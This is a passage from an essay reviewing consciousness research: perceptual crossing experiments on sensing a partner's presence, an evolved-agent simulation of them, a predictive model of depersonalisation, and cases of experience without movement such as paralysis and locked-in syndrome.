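| Share of contacts | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to contacts | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

But the bottom row shows that the participants weren't recognising their partners. Per encounter, they clicked at least as often for the lure as for the partner. They did well because they met the partner much more often. People tended to turn back after touching something, so two partners who met kept meeting. The lure soon moved off, because the person it was copying was still searching elsewhere.

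Taking part in the interaction therefore measurably affected where people ended up, but there was no sign that it changed how they experienced the partner. In a follow-up, Lenay and Stewart gave each of the three objects its own sound and asked 20 people to say which was which. The participants identified all three correctly in 60 of 80 sessions, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. But they could have worked out the answer by noticing which moving object they met most often.

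Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, therefore removed the sounds and told 17 pairs to work as teams. Each pair had 15 one-minute trials. Each person could click once per trial and received no feedback. This time the participants did seem to recognise each other, clicking after 1.17 per cent of contacts with the partner, compared with 0.65 per cent for the lure and 0.20 per cent for the fixed object.

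After each trial in which they had clicked, participants also rated how clearly they had experienced their partner at that moment, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (clear experience). Froese and two new colleagues, with another co-author, later repeated the study with ten pairs in Mexico City and up to 20 trials per pair. Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, published how often people gave each rating, from which one can work out the averages:

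| Average clarity | 2014 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners clicked correctly | 3.11 | 3.15 |
| Only this person clicked correctly | 2.75 | 2.55 |
| This person clicked wrongly | 2.89 | 2.66 |

In both studies, people had the clearest sense of their partner when the two had recognised each other. Recognising the partner without being recognised in return didn't make that sense clearer. In the first study, the difference between joint success and a wrong click fell just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.072), and the simple tests didn't account for the same people giving many ratings. The second study used a better model that did account for this, and found an effect of joint success but no clear effect of individual success.

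Froese and his co-authors also cite a version with adolescents, led independently by Karlijn Hermans and colleagues (2020). It used only six trials and found the same link with joint success. Other papers, including *Time-Series Analysis of Embodied Interaction* and *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception*, reanalyse the 2014 recordings, so they aren't replications.

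People can evidently feel a partner's presence when the partner isn't there at that moment. Those who had clicked on the lure or the fixed object still rated the partner's presence, on average, not far below "almost clear".

What each person feels on their finger also differs when both succeed. In the 2014 study, Froese and colleagues measured how evenly partners took turns moving and being touched in the ten seconds before a click, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.23 before joint successes and 0.14 when only one person was right. A functionalist can say that people responded to this pattern of touches, and that the partner mattered only by helping produce it.

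To test that explanation, researchers would have to give someone the same pattern without a partner. Because a different movement should have produced a different touch, a recording would match only if she moved exactly as before. If she did, her brain would receive the same signals and she would presumably give the same rating. An enactivist could still say her experience was different because nobody was responding to her, but her rating couldn't show this.

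In the 2020 study, Froese and colleagues distinguished a weak view, that interaction shapes each person's own experience, from a strong one, that two people can share a single experience. If the strong view was right, they expected clarity to be linked to partners clicking within three seconds of each other. These clicks were more common when both partners were right, but they had no clear independent effect on clarity. The results therefore support the weak view much better than the strong one.

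### Simulated partners

Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007), in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, built a computer model of the first perceptual crossing experiment, which a journal published in 2008. Each simulated agent had touch sensors and a small artificial neural network that moved it left or right along the 600-unit loop. The researchers didn't program a strategy. They started with random networks, kept the ones that did best, made slightly altered copies and repeated the process. An agent's score was the average over time of

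1 − (distance from partner ÷ 300)

so it scored 1 for staying exactly on its partner and 0 for staying on the opposite side of the loop.

At first the agents evolved to stop at whatever they touched. They scanned back and forth over things, as people do, only when the researchers added a short delay between touching something and sensing it. Di Paolo and colleagues suggest that people may also scan partly because their reactions are slow, and predict that longer delays would produce wider scans.

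The agents soon learned to avoid the lure, for the same reason that people spent little time on it. Fixed objects were harder to tell from partners, because two agents that keep turning back meet repeatedly in the same place, which produces much the same pattern of touches as crossing a fixed object. The agents told them apart by how long each touch lasted. An agent crosses a partner coming the other way at the same speed in about half the time it takes to cross a fixed object of the same size, so the partner seems smaller. When the researchers made the fixed object smaller, the agent mistook it for a partner.

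The model reproduces the human pattern of movement fairly well, including the scanning and the tendency of partners to stay together. It may also explain why people had twice as many contacts with the fixed object as with the lure. But people rarely clicked on the fixed object, so they probably recognised it in some way that the agents didn't. Di Paolo and colleagues say that the agents' strategy is not direct evidence of the one people use. The agents also didn't click or rate how clearly they sensed anyone, so the model leaves out the measure most relevant to subjective presence.

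Two-month-olds will interact with their mothers over a live video link, but become upset if they see a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. Di Paolo and colleagues made a second model to study this finding, in which an agent had to stay with a live partner but leave a recording of that partner. The agent succeeded without a separate mechanism for detecting responses, although the obvious explanation for the babies' distress is that they detect that the mother isn't responding. Live partners corrected for each other's small errors, while the recording couldn't, so the agent soon lost contact with it.

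This is a good reason not to assume that every social ability is entirely inside one person's head. But it doesn't support the claim that participation escapes functional description, because the model is itself a functional description of two agents together. And if the agents have no experience, as nearly everyone would assume, then two systems can affect each other in this way without either being present to the other.

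### When the world seems unreal

In 2012, Seth and his colleagues Keisuke Suzuki and Hugo Critchley proposed a model of presence, the sense that the world and oneself in it are real. According to the model, people have this sense when the brain's predictions of signals from inside the body are precise and successfully account for those signals. A connected part of the model predicts the results of a person's own movements, which gives her a sense of controlling them. The researchers thought the anterior insula, a region folded inside the cortex, was important for comparing predictions with bodily signals.

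They used the model to explain depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves, as if watching their own lives from outside, and the world may seem flat or dreamlike. On the model, the brain's predictions about the body have become too vague to account for the signals coming from it. For example, when someone runs upstairs, her brain might predict only that her heart will beat between 60 and 160 times a minute, which rules out very little.

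The evidence for this explanation is limited. A brain-imaging study in 2001 found that six patients with depersonalisation disorder had weaker responses in the insula to disgusting pictures than healthy people. But in 2014 Matthias Michal and colleagues found that 24 patients could sense their own heartbeats about as well as 26 healthy people. The model could still be right, because counting heartbeats isn't the same as predicting them precisely, but the predictions still need to be tested directly.

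Even if the model is right, it doesn't explain subjective presence in the sense of an experience being there for someone. A person with depersonalisation still has experiences, including the feeling of unreality, which distresses her because it is there for her. The model is also functional, since it explains the feeling of reality by how the brain compares predictions with signals.

### Experience without movement

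Action, in the sense of moving the body at the time, can't be necessary for experience. The clearest evidence comes from paralysis. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let his colleagues paralyse him completely with the drug curare while they kept him breathing artificially. He stayed conscious and could afterwards describe what had happened around him.

Dreams are further evidence for this. During the stage of sleep that brings the most vivid dreams, the brain stem blocks most movement, though the eyes still move. Some sleepers know they are dreaming and can answer questions with eye or facial movements. In a 2021 study of 36 people by Karen Konkoly and colleagues, such dreamers correctly answered 29 of 158 questions. They gave no answer to most of the others, but the correct answers show that some of them were having experiences at the time, rather than inventing dreams after waking.

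People with locked-in syndrome are awake but can usually move only their eyes or eyelids. In a survey published in 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues analysed answers from 65 such patients, of whom 47 said they were happy. In 2022 researchers described a man with motor neurone disease who could no longer reliably control even his eyes. With electrodes in his brain, he learned to choose letters by raising or lowering the activity of his neurons, and spelled out messages to his family.

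Supporters of sensorimotor theory can answer that these people had years of practice moving and still know how their movements would change what they perceive. Attempted movement can also affect experience. When the researcher John Stevens had himself paralysed in the 1970s and tried to move his eyes, the scene seemed to shift although his eyes hadn't moved. This answer is plausible, but it implies that much of this mastery is in the brain, where a functionalist would also look for it.

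These cases count against the idea that experience requires overt movement, but not against the idea that it requires metabolism or feedback. Smith's heart was beating and his cells were maintaining themselves, so an enactivist can say that he was still a living body with something at stake. His neurons were also affecting one another, as integrated information theory requires.

### What changes along with participation

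In all these experiments, changing how much someone participated also changed their causal organisation or the signals reaching their brain. A functionalist can therefore attribute any difference in experience to the change in organisation or signals, just as with changes in φ.

Critics of functionalism can accept the same results, because every subject whose experience the researchers studied was alive. The Cogitate study had the same limitation. If a sense of someone's presence becomes clearer when two people respond to each other, that may be because a certain pattern of signals is enough to produce it, or because living bodies make sense of the world by responding to it.

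Researchers could pair people with a computer program that responds as a human partner does, without telling them. If people gave its presence the same clarity ratings as another person's, that would show that a responsive program can make people feel that someone is there, but not that the program experienced anyone's presence.
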